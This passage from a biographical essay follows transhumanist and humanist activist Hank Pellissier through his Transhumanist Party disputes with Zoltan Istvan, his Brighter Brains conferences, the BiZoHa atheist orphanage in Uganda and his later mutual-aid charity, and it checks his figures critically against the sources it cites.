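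Istvan replied mostly to Twyman and the petitioners, and he didn't name Pellissier in the Motherboard essay. In 2015 he called Twyman's post a power grab and compared the party to a startup too small for real democracy. He said he would give the party to the people "when enough people have signed up for it". A year later he argued that critics should not "confuse legality with legitimacy", and that legitimacy comes from supporters, not from a government office. He noted that the petitioners had lowered their target from 1,000 signatures to 100, and concluded that most transhumanists were on his side.

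The distinction between legality and legitimacy is reasonable, and many movements have started without permission. But if legitimacy comes from supporters, then their number and how much say they have matter, and Istvan wrote in the same essay that he had not been much concerned with membership or rules. A short petition doesn't show that everyone who didn't sign it backed him, since most of them may not have cared. By his own figures, the party took in about $150 a month in donations, which isn't evidence of a large following either.

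Istvan stepped down after the election, and Stolyarov, the former Transhumanity.net editor, became chairman. The party's name remained contentious. On his archived site, Istvan still says "Transhumanist Party" is a registered trademark. A trademark owner can object when others use a confusingly similar name for similar services, which is an awkward power for one person to have over a movement's party. Pellissier wrote about the trademark, among other topics, on Transhumanity.net years after he had given the site away.

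Istvan had told his critics that they could "go off and form their own parties", and within a year there was one called the Transhuman Party. In Pellissier (2017), *Transhuman Party promotes Radical Democracy & Collective Intelligence*, a notice filed under Pellissier's name on the IEET site, the party's promoters declared that each of the world's 7.6 billion people deserved equal political power. They wanted an egalitarian, "anti-hierarchal" future brought about by "egoless" and altruistic reformers. The notice doesn't mention Istvan, but the party was founded partly in reaction to him, which may explain why its first announcement used the word "egoless". The notice is dated 29 September 2017, so the party existed by then, although some accounts place its founding in October.

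Equal power for 7.6 billion people would be a far larger change than anything in Istvan's 20-point platform, which included partial digital democracy and ranked voting in one country. The short notice on the IEET site contains no plan for achieving this. Pellissier kept the principle, however, and published an essay called "A modest proposal for global egalitarianism" in 2020.

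## The Brighter Brains Institute: from conferences to aid in Uganda, 2013 to 2026

Pellissier founded the Brighter Brains Institute (BBI) around 2013, after his first term at IEET, to raise intelligence and protect brain health. In his essay on Ashkenazi Jews, he had looked for habits that any family could copy. He also self-published a book, *Brighter Brains: 225 Ways to Elevate or Injure IQ*.

The word "injure" in that subtitle helps explain how a brain institute became an aid charity. Hunger can do a child great harm, while a new diet or supplement probably does little for a well-fed adult in California. In an interview for Motherboard's *A Transhumanist Wants to Feed DIY Soylent to Starving Children* in July 2014, Pellissier said that a billion people had intestinal parasites that damage the brain and 850 million were malnourished. He called this "a lot of unnecessary brain damage". Researchers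 dispute how much deworming helps children learn, but few doubt that severe malnutrition early in life does harm.

### Transhuman Visions

He began with conferences, though. The first Transhuman Visions ran for twelve hours on 1 February 2014 at Fort Mason in San Francisco. Tickets cost $35, according to io9, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Brad Carmack at Transhuman Visions Conference* (2014) reported that they sold out three and a half weeks early. Green's *Transhumanism, Ethics, and the Internet* put the audience at about 300.

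Rich Lee, one of the speakers, had magnets implanted in his body to extend his senses and chips in his hands that opened locks. Others recommended periodic fasting, or orange glasses in the evening for better sleep. Aubrey de Grey, the best-known speaker, thought $50 billion would bring significant gains against aging, and agreed to shave off his long beard for a $1 million donation. Randal Koene won great applause for his plan to get researchers to cooperate on whole brain emulation, the reproduction of a brain's workings in a computer.

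Zoltan Istvan suggested that speaking against transhumanism might be a crime, and perhaps should be illegal, because it could lead to deaths. Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, saw a danger in this thinking because someone who believes in an infinite good, such as endless life, can use it to excuse any finite harm. Pellissier used the word "utopia" as freely as anyone at the conference, but he soon began to measure his in classrooms and school lunches, whose benefits people can weigh against their cost.

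He held the second Transhuman Visions on 1 March in Piedmont, with Max More, a founder of Extropianism, and Natasha Vita-More as keynote speakers. IEET's *Transhumanist Visions Conference 1* (2014) listed sixteen other participants, including Pellissier, as well as a robotics club. The advertised topics ranged from smart drugs and cryonics to Mormon transhumanism.

Later biographies credit him with eight Transhuman Visions conferences. Only these two clearly had that name, but he produced or co-produced at least four more events in 2014, including one about religion. For the June conference on existential risks, BBI paid the airfare of an activist from FEMEN, a feminist group known for topless protests, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Global Existential Risks & Radical Futures*.

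On 20 September he and two partners put on a conference about AI and the singularity. Meetup's *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity conference* listed, among other questions, when AI would reach human-level general intelligence, whether its intelligence would then "explode" and how serious the risks were. Peter Voss, whose AI company was the lead sponsor, was the keynote speaker. Pellissier was not among the announced speakers.

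The conference closest to BBI's original purpose took place that autumn. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Emotional Health and Intelligence* (2014) advertised free smart drugs from the main sponsor, NaturalStacks. The keynote speaker, the neuroscientist Jyoti Mishra, worked both at the University of California, San Francisco and for a co-sponsor, Posit Science. With these sponsors, attendees were probably less likely to hear that such products don't work.

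### Phones, farmland and Soylent

In his talk at the 2014 religion conference, *Seeking Religion; Finding Charity*, Pellissier explained why transhumanists had disappointed him. While he was managing director, IEET had asked him to collect used cell phones for Africa. He promised James Hughes a thousand but got a hundred. His mother, a Catholic who volunteered at a thrift store, brought in 30. His brother got 30 from his company's employees, and a Mormon named Roger Hansen collected another 30. The last ten came from friends who weren't transhumanists. Atheist transhumanists gave none, although his survey had found that 90 percent of transhumanists were atheists.

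Transhumanists donated no phones, and Pellissier suspected that they cared a lot about living a long time and not much about poor people in Africa. It was a poor result for a movement that hopes to improve the human race, even though donating was less convenient for them. Three people who each had somewhere to collect phones supplied 90 of them, while most transhumanists knew each other online and would have had to mail in their old phones one at a time.

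He said that the one thing he had kept from Catholicism was the belief that charity is the greatest virtue, and that charity was now his religion. He wanted transhumanists to be the most generous people of all, and to stop suggesting that the rich would live forever while the poor stayed poor.

He called this "transhumanitarian". If transhuman means better than human, he told Xiao in 2016, then being "super generous" should be part of it. This is more a play on words than an argument, since people can want a longer life or a better memory without wanting to become kinder. He said of the campaign, "I was not entirely successful." Humanists and atheists had given him much more, mainly because there were more of them, but he now called the transhumanists very generous for their number. One transhumanist donor, the cryonics company Alcor, helped build a clinic. Bernstein recalls Pellissier joking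 that Alcor, which hopes to extend its clients' lives indefinitely, was paying for Ugandans to live at least to 60.

In the religion talk, Pellissier also gave a less cheerful account of the Mangyan land he had bought in the Philippines during his Kids' Co-op days. He had expected the villagers to grow bell peppers and never need him again. Around 2009, his contact there told him that the 60 people who had moved onto the land had grown to 300. He offered condoms, and she replied that they were Catholic. He was so angry that he sent no money and answered no emails for about a year and a half.

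He blamed the birth rate, but births can't account for most of that growth. By his own dates, he had been helping the Mangyan for only about five years by then. Even if half of the original 60 were women of childbearing age, each would have needed to have eight children in that time. Many of the 300 must have moved there, perhaps because there was land and a donor. In 2014, when the villagers needed about $4,000, he emailed some 40 Catholic churches, schools and colleges to say that they were partly responsible for the bill. His childhood parish had not replied by the time of the talk, but a Filipino friend gave $2,000.

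That summer he tried Soylent, a powdered meal replacement popular with Silicon Valley engineers. The company declined to donate any, so he turned to hobbyists who mixed their own version, and he set out to raise $5,000 for materials and shipping. He planned to send two tonnes to 140 Mangyan children to add protein to their diet of cassava and sweet potatoes.

The dietitian Mariette Abrahams told Motherboard that this could be dangerous. Starved people who suddenly eat concentrated food can suffer refeeding syndrome, a shift in body chemistry that is sometimes fatal. Mixing the powder with unsafe water could also give the children diarrhea. She added that the shipment would last only two weeks. That estimate seems to assume that the children would eat nothing else. As a supplement, the powder would have lasted longer and carried less risk of refeeding syndrome. Her warning about the water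 is stronger, because Pellissier had hoped that Hansen would help clean up the village supply.

Abrahams also asked who was giving consent for the children. Pellissier admitted that he hadn't thought much about it, then said it sounded like another reason for not giving to charity. This doesn't answer the question, and doing so would have taken little more than a conversation with the parents and a local doctor. Some Soylent apparently reached the Mangyan, since the project reports listed beside Humanist Mutual Aid Network's *Tax Records* include one about deworming them and providing "Eggs & Soylent".

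### BiZoHa

Pellissier's partner in Uganda, Bwambale Robert Musubaho, was already running schools. Born in the western district of Kasese in 1979, he lost his parents at five and worked as a barber to get through high school. According to the Freedom From Religion Foundation's *Bwambale Robert Musubaho*, he took a biology degree, lost his faith in the early 2000s and founded the Kasese Humanist School in 2011. Sloat, in *An Atheist Ugandan Orphanage Beats Back Superstition and Zealotry With Science*, dates the break with religion to the late 1980s, though Musubaho would have been ten at most.

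Pellissier's accounts differ on whose idea the orphanage was. He told the Santa Barbara humanists that in 2014 he saw Christians online taunting atheists for not having one, and that he suggested it to Musubaho. But in *BiZoHa (in Uganda)*, Pellissier (2015) wrote that an orphanage had been Musubaho's dream for many years. Perhaps Musubaho already wanted an orphanage when Pellissier proposed calling it atheist. The name BiZoHa comes from the first names of the three American fundraisers, Biba Kavass (an economics teacher in Memphis), Zoltan Istvan and Hank Pellissier, and leaves out Musubaho, who was to be the director.

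They launched the appeal in February 2015, and Istvan promoted it in his Motherboard column. They raised $5,835 in 29 hours. Pellissier gave the goal as $4,506, but the budget on GoFundMe's *BiZoHa Orphanage* totals $5,798, so the organizers may have raised the target as money came in. Pellissier counted 97 donors, including 33 who gave $100 or more. One of those 33 gave $1,000, so together they must have given at least $4,200.

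The largest item was $3,122 for the building, a home for 15 to 20 orphans. Food was $996 for seven weeks. At that rate, feeding the children would cost about $7,400 a year, more than the whole appeal raised, although Istvan had told readers the money would cover a year's food. Pellissier and Musubaho planned to make the orphanage self-sufficient within a year by selling crops from a seven-acre farm and drinks from a roadside stand. After three months the main building was finished, and the organizers were raising money for staff, who would earn $700 a year.

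Donors were still giving money in April 2016. By then they had paid for solar panels, a $1,200 kitchen, a tractor and a clinic. Pellissier estimated the total at about $45,000. Christine de Brabander, BiZoHa's project manager, had raised most of it through posts on Reddit's atheism forum. Pellissier told Sloat he preferred this "democratic model" to writing grant applications.

That July, Pellissier told Xiao that $1,000 would build a classroom for 60 children in Uganda, $500 would pay a clinic's medic for a year, $46 would cover an orphan's tuition for a year, and $25 would buy lunch for 250 children. At those prices, the $45,000 would have built 45 classrooms or paid a year's tuition for almost a thousand orphans. BBI was by then helping sixteen schools, eleven of them humanist.

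BiZoHa's backers called it "the world's first atheist orphanage", much as Pellissier had called his 2009 film festival the first of its kind. Sloat points out that the description could also fit any orphanage in North Korea, and the officially atheist Soviet Union ran orphanages for decades. The futurist B.J. Murphy told Istvan that secular orphanages already existed around the world but didn't label themselves atheist. BiZoHa may have been the first private orphanage to advertise itself as atheist, and that label brought in the donations.

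Murphy also disliked the idea of atheists trying to convert people, but Pellissier told Xiao that he was an "atheist missionary" who hiked to remote villages to tell people to leave their "foolish and damaging creeds". He said this repaired what the priests before him had done. Two years earlier, he had complained that militant atheists did little but bash believers, and had asked transhumanists to be more tolerant of religion.

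He also said of the humanist schools, "we forbid religious influence." Sloat found BiZoHa less strict. It taught the standard government curriculum and had no prayers or services. One of its ten values was "NO SUPERSTITION", but nobody enforced belief, and children could spend the holidays with religious relatives. The two accounts are compatible, because a school can keep religion out of its lessons without requiring its pupils to be atheists.

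Sloat still thought the school was more like the religious schools of the colonial era than the people running it would like to admit. Missionaries also offered education along with a worldview, and poor families often took the nearest decent school whatever it taught. The comparison is weakened by Musubaho's role, since he is Ugandan, came to humanism by himself and founded his school before he met Pellissier. But children who depend on an orphanage for food and a bed are not well placed to disagree with it, whether it is atheist or Catholic.

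There is also a case against foreign-funded orphanages of any kind. Darling's *The Ugandan Orphanage Business* cites a BBC report that vast sums from abroad go to Ugandan orphanages, many of them illegal. She wants donors to help families stay together instead. Nothing suggests that BiZoHa was illegal, but some of its children evidently had relatives to go home to. At the original budget's rate, food alone cost roughly $370 to $490 a year per child in the home, while tuition for an orphan living with an aunt or grandmother cost $46. For children with such relatives, Pellissier's own prices are a reason to pay the family instead, though this wouldn't help a child who had nobody.

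### From Brighter Brains to mutual aid

BBI became Humanist Global Charity in 2020 and Humanist Mutual Aid Network (HuMAN) in 2023. As Humanist Global Charity, it gave about $100,000 a year, and Bernstein heard Pellissier describe projects ranging from a cricket farm to milk goats for Roma families in Europe. Some projects had failed, including one that gave out condoms, which the recipients sold. By its own account, the charity spent a lot of time thinking up new kinds of projects so that its sponsors wouldn't get bored, which is not a good way to choose what poor people need.

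Humanist Mutual Aid Network sent a record $132,600 to partners in 37 countries in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Nigeria got the most, $25,203, followed by Chad and India. Uganda came ninth, with $5,518. For Uganda, the network's *2025 Logbook (Allocations)* lists $3,025 for building at a humanist primary school in Kanungu, $2,297 for dog care and rabies prevention in the Rwenzori area, and $195 for a safe house. BiZoHa got nothing from the network that year, though it may have had other donors.

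The logbook lists even small expenses, such as $32 for peanut butter and jam and $3 for website costs. HuMAN spent $146,196 in 2025, of which $13,596, or about 9 percent, went to administration, travel and bank fees. The logbook lists only $48,722 in income, including two checks totaling $30,000. It includes no explanation for the gap of more than $97,000 between income and spending. HuMAN may have been spending money from earlier years, or the income list may be incomplete.

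Most of the grants were for a few hundred dollars, and many funded small businesses meant to support a school or shelter, as the farm and roadside stand were meant to support BiZoHa. In 2025, the Maikunkele Safe House in Nigeria received money for a corn farm, a bakery, a hand-driven tractor and a laundry. Several small incomes may be safer than one, but a shelter that needs a new business every few months is not yet self-sufficient. HuMAN paid partners to inspect projects, but the logbook records only its spending, not the businesses' earnings.

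### Sharing the money

In his November 2020 essay *A Modest Proposal for Global Egalitarianism*, Pellissier wanted to use politics to do what his charity did with small grants. He proposed redistributing wealth, opening borders and replacing politicians with direct votes, none of which requires new technology. He also recommended Istvan's plan to lease federal land and pay Americans $1,000 a month, though he had attacked Istvan's candidacy five years earlier.

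He calculated that an equal division of the world's income would give each person $17,110 a year, and doubled this to $34,220 because economists expect open borders to make the world much richer. He then treated that average as a cap. Elsewhere in the essay he said that nobody needs more than $10 million, which someone earning $34,220 a year would need almost 300 years to save. He didn't choose between equal incomes and a limit on fortunes, which are very different policies.

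His case for open borders has a similar problem. To reassure workers who feared for their jobs, he said most people choose not to move. But the large economic gains he counted on depend on large numbers of people moving to where they can earn more. He also suggested that citizens might have to pass information and logic tests to vote. By his own figures, 775 million people were illiterate, and they would be among the first to lose the vote in a system meant to make everyone equal.

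In 2023 he started a protest group that held theatrical street rallies for a ceasefire in Gaza. By July 2025 he had taken up limitarianism, the view that there should be a limit on how much anyone may own, and had set up a website for it called Share the Money. Limitarians argue that great fortunes undermine political equality and that the surplus would do more good elsewhere. The second argument fits his earlier work, as he had spent years working out what $46 could buy.

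Humanist Mutual Aid Network (HuMAN) planned more than 120 projects for 2026 in eighteen African countries, India and the United States. It was also paying African writers for essays through an online school, The Free HuMAN Academy. HuMAN's *Cameo 2026* shows how it divided one $10,000 gift, including $60 for a grain silo in Sierra Leone and $185 for a workshop in Nigeria that teaches refugees to make caps. Both projects also appear in the 2025 logbook at $300 each, so HuMAN may be crediting several donors with a share of the same project.
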